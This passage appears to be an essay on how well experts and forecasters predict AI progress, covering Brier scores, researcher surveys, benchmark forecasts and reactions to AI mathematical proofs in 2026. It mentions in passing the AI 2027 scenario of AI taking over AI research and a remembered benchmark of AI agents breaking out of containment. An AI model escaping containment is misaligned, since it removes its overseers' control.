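Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible one scores 1. The panel's median of 20% for 2030, if we count the September proof as the event, scores

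(0.2 − 1)² = 0.64

This score looks bad, since anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.04.

Suppose the true chance was 20%. A forecaster who reported 20% would expect a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. One who believed 20% but reported 30% would expect 0.17, which is slightly worse, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. But even a forecaster who knows the true chance and reports it will score 0.64 on about one in five such questions.

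Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so testing it requires a group of forecasts. If someone gives 20% to each of ten unrelated events and five happen, we have reason to doubt the forecaster, because that would happen only about 3% of the time if the 20% figures were right. We learn almost nothing about calibration when a single 20% event happens.

We can learn a little more by comparing forecasters. An expert who said 50% gave the event five times the probability given by one who said 10%. Since the event happened, that is a reason to trust the first expert somewhat more, provided both understood the rules the same way.

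Having several events helps less than one might think if they share a cause. The tournament's superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the four AI outcomes. If these had been independent, the chance of all four would have been

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about three in 100,000, and we could safely conclude that the forecasts were bad. But all four depended on language models getting better quickly. If they were so closely linked that Olympiad gold could happen only in a world where the other three outcomes happened too, the chance of all four would have been 2.3%. The truth is somewhere in between. A 2.3% event is still quite good evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI, but it is hundreds of times weaker than the first calculation suggests.

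The same applies to the comparison between the two groups. Multiplying the ratios of the probabilities they gave the four outcomes produces odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but using only the Olympiad produces odds of less than 4 to 1.

### The panel's forecasts about programming

The obvious remedy is to ask more short-term questions, and the panel has begun to include them. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

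The five-year error makes the result sound more dramatic than it is. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. The leading models had each solved one before, and together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The experts still underestimated progress, but on a test this small, a few problems can shift a forecast by years.

Even forecasters with excellent records have had trouble predicting AI progress in programming. Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters of 2025, published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), an article in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, says that by February her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

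The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest one reason for such errors. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest time horizon would be by the end of the year, measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

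Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. METR originally found this same rate, but the horizons of later models doubled every three and a half months. METR measured both rates for tasks that models complete half the time, but if the 80% horizon had grown at the faster rate, it would have reached almost eight hours by the end of 2026. The median superforecaster expected it to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert in 2030. The experts' forecast is what one would get by extending a trend, as Yamashita did, and using an outdated growth rate, though the experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

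## Whether researchers change their views after landmark results

The best-known evidence on whether researchers change their minds as AI improves comes from surveys by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and various colleagues. In 2016, AI researchers as a group thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2061. In 2022 they gave 2060, although AlphaGo Zero had since mastered Go without studying human games and GPT-3 had written passable stories. Little more than a year later, they gave 2047.

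### Surveys of AI authors

Grace and her colleagues asked people who had recently published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, and to consider only what would be feasible, even if no one used it.

| Survey | Researchers who took part | Even chance of human-level AI by |
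|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and answers varied enormously between respondents. The surveyors fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average passes 50%.

The 2016 survey opened on 3 May, seven weeks after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol ended. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 21% of the 1,634 authors contacted replied. All of them could take the match into account, and nobody had asked similar people the same question a year earlier, so the survey can't show AlphaGo's effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) looked at 19 surveys going back to 1972. Most gave dates for human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, but those since 2016 mostly gave dates between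 2040 and 2070. These results show no sign that AlphaGo convinced researchers human-level AI was closer.

The survey data can't show which event caused the 13-year change after 2022, though the release of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys and GPT-4 a few months later, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) mentions both. The same survey also repeated questions from the year before about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. On average, the expected dates for these moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of the tasks already seemed less than ten years away, so their dates could not have moved 13 years earlier, but one might have expected nearly all 32 to move earlier.

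In 2023 the researchers gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. That is three years later than their date for machines that do every task better than people, even though those tasks would include solving such problems. The inconsistency may arise because different people answered the two questions, but it suggests that neither date is very reliable.

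OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years after that survey. Researchers who meant what they said in 2023 should have brought forward their date for mathematics by more than twenty years, and probably their date for human-level AI by some smaller amount. It is hard to check whether they have, because Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, though, and researchers can want AI to slow down without having changed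 their minds about how fast it is progressing.

### Different people and different wording

A survey's result can change even if no individual's view does. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others did. If their share of the respondents rose by 30 percentage points between two surveys, the average predicted date would be about three years earlier (0.3 × 11).

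The 2023 survey went to authors from six conferences and journals, whereas the earlier ones had covered only two conferences. Grace and colleagues checked whether the wider pool had changed the results and found that respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. However, only 15% of the people they contacted took part, so the views of the other 85% are unknown.

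The wording of the question matters even more. The surveyors asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and asked the other half for the chance by particular years. In 2023 the first group put human-level AI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Respondents who were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, gave 2116. One would expect the dates for tasks and occupations to be close, since occupations consist of tasks.

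The surveyors used both wordings in every survey and gave them equal weight, so wording doesn't explain the change from 2060 to 2047. In 2023, even the wording that produced the later date gave an answer of 34 years, compared with the combined answer of 37 years in 2022. The group's view therefore seems to have changed. But the answer can double depending on the wording, so the question is a poor way to measure how much one year's events should count.

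The best way to measure whether researchers change their views is to ask the same people twice. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. As a group, these 49 forecast 2062 in 2016 (46 years away) and 2076 in 2019 (57 years away). With so few people, the change could easily be chance. Still, their forecast moved later despite the appearance of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and GPT-2 between the surveys.

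Zhang and colleagues also surveyed almost 300 people who had published more recently. Their forecast for human-level AI was 2060, compared with 2058 in 2016 when both sets of answers were analysed in the same way. The newer survey used a slightly easier definition of human-level AI, which required machines to be better than a typical paid worker at 90% of economically relevant tasks. Some other forecasts changed a great deal. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2059, but in 2019 they expected it by 2034. Zhang and colleagues think the progress of language models may explain this. Researchers seem to have changed their forecasts for the tasks closest to the new results but not their general forecast, as one would expect if they think success at one task is weak evidence of success at others.

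### The same question after nine months

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has a much larger matched group. In the summer of 2025, it asked members how much AI would affect society by 2040, and they gave a probability for each level of a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, as a technology of the decade, while electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

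The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point.

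This may look sluggish after nine months of rapid progress, but one can estimate how far a sensible forecaster ought to move. People who already expect AI to improve quickly have no reason to change their forecast when it does. They can't expect their own forecast to rise, because if they did, they should raise it now. They can expect it to move one way or the other as evidence arrives, and for well-formed beliefs there is a rule about how much:

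Expected sum of squared revisions = variance of the first forecast

In 2026 the average expert gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, with the remaining 30% on lower levels. The standard deviation, which measures how widely a forecast is spread, is roughly 1.2 levels here, so the variance, which is its square, is about 1.4. Nine months is about a twentieth of the time from summer 2025 to the end of 2040. If evidence arrives at a steady rate, the expected squared revision over nine months is therefore 1.4/20, or 0.07. A typical revision is the square root of that, about a quarter of a level. The experts' average moved by a fifth of a level, which is close to this estimate.

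By the same calculation, hardly anyone should have moved by more than a whole level, but 26% did. Some of them may have seen evidence that others missed. But 11% moved down by that much while AI was improving quickly, which suggests that many people read the scale differently the second time or couldn't remember their first answer. Individual answers were probably too unstable rather than too stable. The average is more trustworthy because much of this noise cancels out.

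A better sign that forecasters update too slowly is that they keep having to revise a forecast in the same direction. The panel's forecasts about programming and METR's time horizons fit this description. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, though not by much. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

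Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, included himself. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He had also projected where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 if it continued, and his figures turned out to be too low. He has an interest in concluding that people like him were right to worry, but he based that conclusion on figures he had published beforehand.

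The panel's long-range forecast doesn't seem much nearer than that of the researchers surveyed in 2023. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists, and put the most likely midpoint at 2050. The definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. That is easier to meet than the 2023 survey's standard, which required AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet the panel's date is three years later. The panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, which may account for some of the difference.

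In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) suggests why a whole field might be slow to change its views. She compares science to a court, which ignores rumours even when they are good evidence. Scientists admit only evidence strong enough to persuade colleagues who started with different views, so the field often reaches the truth long after some individuals have. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, about eighty years before there was anything like a consensus. Cotra thinks these rules are useful for building shared knowledge. But they don't justify survey answers that lag behind the evidence, because a survey collects each person's own best guess.

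### What researchers say they are watching

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and asked what would change their minds. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, shortly after the Olympiad gold medals. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviews focused on whether AI would take over AI research itself, and 22 of them covered milestones that might show this was happening.

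Coding came up most often, eight times. One professor wanted to see a system write 10,000 lines of code without an error. A company researcher was watching for METR's time horizon to reach 40 hours, and thought this might take another five doublings. Five doublings would take until the summer of 2028 at METR's original rate of one every seven months, but only until early 2027 at the later rate of one every three and a half months. Such a milestone is useful because it also shows when failure to reach it would start to count as evidence.

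Single demonstrations came up five times, including success in mathematics competitions, the discovery of a new algorithm and a model that trains another without help. Others were waiting for AI to make researchers ten times as productive, or for companies to start keeping their best models to themselves. So most of these people were watching measures of useful work. Someone who reacted calmly to a famous proof in 2026 may have been watching for something else, and may have said so in advance.

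Field and colleagues found that company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected it to need conceptual breakthroughs. The two groups also explained this split differently. One former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories remembered the objections of two and four years earlier, which had "just turned out to be false". A professor called scepticism a cultural habit in academia, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Others pointed out that people who already share the companies' view are more likely to join them, and that companies have investors to impress.

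These explanations predict different reactions to the next landmark result. If company researchers expect more because they see unreleased models, academics' expectations should rise to match when those models come out. If the companies attract people who already expected more, the gap will remain. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations. Field and colleagues approached 182 people, chosen for their variety of opinion, so the proportions in their sample don't represent AI researchers as a whole.

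### How experts reacted to AlphaGo

*Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected comments from four AI researchers when DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui in January 2016. Francesca Rossi of IBM said researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but "did not expect this to happen so soon". Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said many experts had not expected it within a decade.

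Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was more careful. He couldn't say whether AlphaGo's win was as big a result as Kasparov's defeat, because Fan Hui was much weaker than the best player in the world. But since Fan Hui had not won a single game, Russell could no longer predict with confidence that people would stay ahead for much longer. This is a good way to update on a lopsided score against a weaker opponent, because the score made a low estimate of AlphaGo's strength much less plausible without showing how strong it was.

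Bart Selman of Cornell University thought Deep Blue was still the greater achievement in absolute terms, because it had beaten the world's best player. But he considered AlphaGo more significant as AI research, because it was the first clear combination of deep learning with a search algorithm. He thought superhuman Go was now quite likely within reach, and AlphaGo beat Lee seven weeks later.

All four changed or qualified their expectations about Go, and Rossi and Selman also expected the methods to be useful elsewhere. None of them told Conn that human-level AI was now closer. Similarly, the researchers surveyed in 2019 revised their forecasts for particular tasks much more than their general forecast.

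### How experts reacted to the proofs of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 came much closer together. OpenAI's proof in September showed that a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down, if a smooth outside force acts on it. The case without an outside force is still open. The proof is 166 pages long, cost at least about $15 million in computing, and builds on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The people involved still dispute how to divide the credit.

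On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Later that month, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logical puzzles. Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

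In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thought people would remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. He compared it to move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which professionals at first took for a mistake.

A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. He no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. He thought the singularity, a period in which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, had already started, but very unevenly, and gave the example that he still had to unload the dishwasher.

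A public reversal like this can look more sudden than the evidence behind it. Aaronson dates the first signs to AlphaGo, ten years earlier, and thinks language models and coding agents made them much clearer. If so, he had reasons to change his view a little in most of those years. He gave no probabilities before or after, so nobody can tell how much of his change came from that September's news and how much was overdue. He says he will keep asking himself why he was wrong.

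Aaronson and his fellow complexity theorist Lance Fortnow have drawn different conclusions about how close a proof is for P versus NP. This Millennium problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Both men believe the answer is no. On his blog in late November, Aaronson said that for the first time he felt in his bones that a proof was not far off. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, saw no good approach to the problem and repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

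Aaronson is extrapolating from the rate at which AI has solved other problems, while Fortnow is judging this problem by the methods available for it. Fortnow's unchanged view isn't necessarily stubborn, because an AI system that solves hundreds of problems may still fail at the hardest. But his judgement depends on which approaches people can see. The proofs of 2026 weaken it somewhat, because a system that can find new approaches may not need one that a person already considers promising.

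The failure of the exponential time hypothesis should also have made both men slightly less sure that P ≠ NP. Although the two are different questions, the hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, so its failure rules out some of the ways P ≠ NP could have been true. Someone who had put the probability of the hypothesis at 80% and that of P ≠ NP at 97% should now put P ≠ NP at (97 − 80)/(100 − 80), or 85%.

### The AI Futures Project

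When forecasters publish probabilities, it is easier to see what changed their views. The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, AI would take over AI research between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier.

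The group's forecasts changed a great deal over the next three months. Its main milestone is an AI system so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best researchers in the world and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected such a system soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down.

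The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The group calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The Navier–Stokes proof and the October manuscripts had appeared in the meantime, but the forecasters gave more weight to a measurement of what they were trying to predict. The Riemann proof came ten days after their announcement, so it played no part.

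The model gave this outcome a probability below 4%, which is a good reason to doubt the model but doesn't show how to fix it. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the error and reached no firm conclusion. When they kept the old model and selected only the runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date depends on METR's central estimate. If the true speedup is at the low end of METR's range, it would support a much smaller change.

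The group has moved its forecasts later and then earlier again within a year. This counts in the forecasters' favour, though critics can present it as unreliability. Forecasts that had moved in only one direction would be easier to fault, because an observer could then have predicted the next revision.

### Moving the goalposts

Aaronson criticises people who haven't changed their minds. He describes a "shell game" in which someone promises to reconsider when AI does a certain thing, but once AI does it, says nobody ever doubted it would and names something else. To guard against this, he proposes imagining the news of September 2026 sent back to 2006. If he would have agreed then that it looked like the start of a singularity, he has to agree now. He recalls that even sceptical colleagues used to say they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems.

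The test is appealing because it uses a standard from before anyone had a reason to adjust it. But Aaronson is relying on memory for what he and his colleagues would have said. Few of them wrote it down, and people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were.

Another reply is that even a standard people wrote down can turn out to be a poor proxy for what they wanted to know. Chess is the classic case. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. If he had learned then of Deep Blue's 1997 win, he would have had to conclude that general AI would arrive by that year. Under Aaronson's test, he could not have withdrawn that conclusion, even though it was wrong. The sensible response in 1997 was to stop using chess as a test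 of general intelligence, since Deep Blue clearly could do nothing else.

Information that people lacked in 2006 can justify changing the standard by which they judge a result, but it rarely justifies ignoring the result altogether. Someone in 2006 might have thought there was a 20% chance that AI's general ability would be rising fast by 2026. They might also have given AI a 50% chance of solving a Millennium problem by then if it was, and a 5% chance if it wasn't. On those figures, the proof multiplies the odds that general ability is rising fast by ten, which raises the probability from 20% to 71%. By 2026 they have also learned that models can be superb where a computer can check the answer and mediocre elsewhere, so they might reasonably raise the 5% to 25%. The proof then only doubles the odds, but that still raises the probability from 20% to 33%. Someone who stays at 20% has to argue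 that the proof was just as likely if general ability was not rising fast.

The new information must also come from somewhere other than the result itself. Tests of AI on open-ended research are one source, because they measure directly whether skill at proofs comes with skill at other work. The argument that a problem can't have been that hard if a machine solved it adds no new information, because it relies only on the result. The excuse made about chess, that the machine could do nothing else, is also weaker now, since Claude is a general-purpose model that people use for all sorts of work.

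The Riemann proof has already produced a dispute of this kind. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) argues that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. By this definition, 17 million lines of Lean code are not a proof. The complaint has some force. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary mathematical language would be about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge admits most of it is probably unnecessary. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

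Many mathematicians made the same complaint in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked far more cases than a person could. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, argued in a lecture in the summer of 2026 that mathematicians should care less about who proves something first and more about explaining proofs well. He said this before the Navier–Stokes proof, so he can't have been making an excuse to discount it.

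De Toffoli and Duede may be right about what mathematicians value, but using their account to deny that AI had become much better at mathematics would be an evasion. No one has been able to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis since it was posed in 1859, so a system that did would show an ability that earlier systems lacked, however ugly its answer.

Some members of the expert panel gave AI a low chance of solving a Millennium problem because they thought a solution would need entirely new concepts. For them, the lack of a solution was evidence that AI couldn't produce such concepts, so a solution has to count as evidence that it can. They could reply that the Navier–Stokes proof extended an approach people had already found. This would be an honest revision, because mathematicians can read the proof and judge how much of it was new. But if AI solves the next problem without an existing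 approach to extend, they will have no reason left for their original forecast.

Fortnow's prediction is harder to reinterpret. He has said that neither people nor machines will prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime, so if a proof appears next year, he can't say he meant a different problem.
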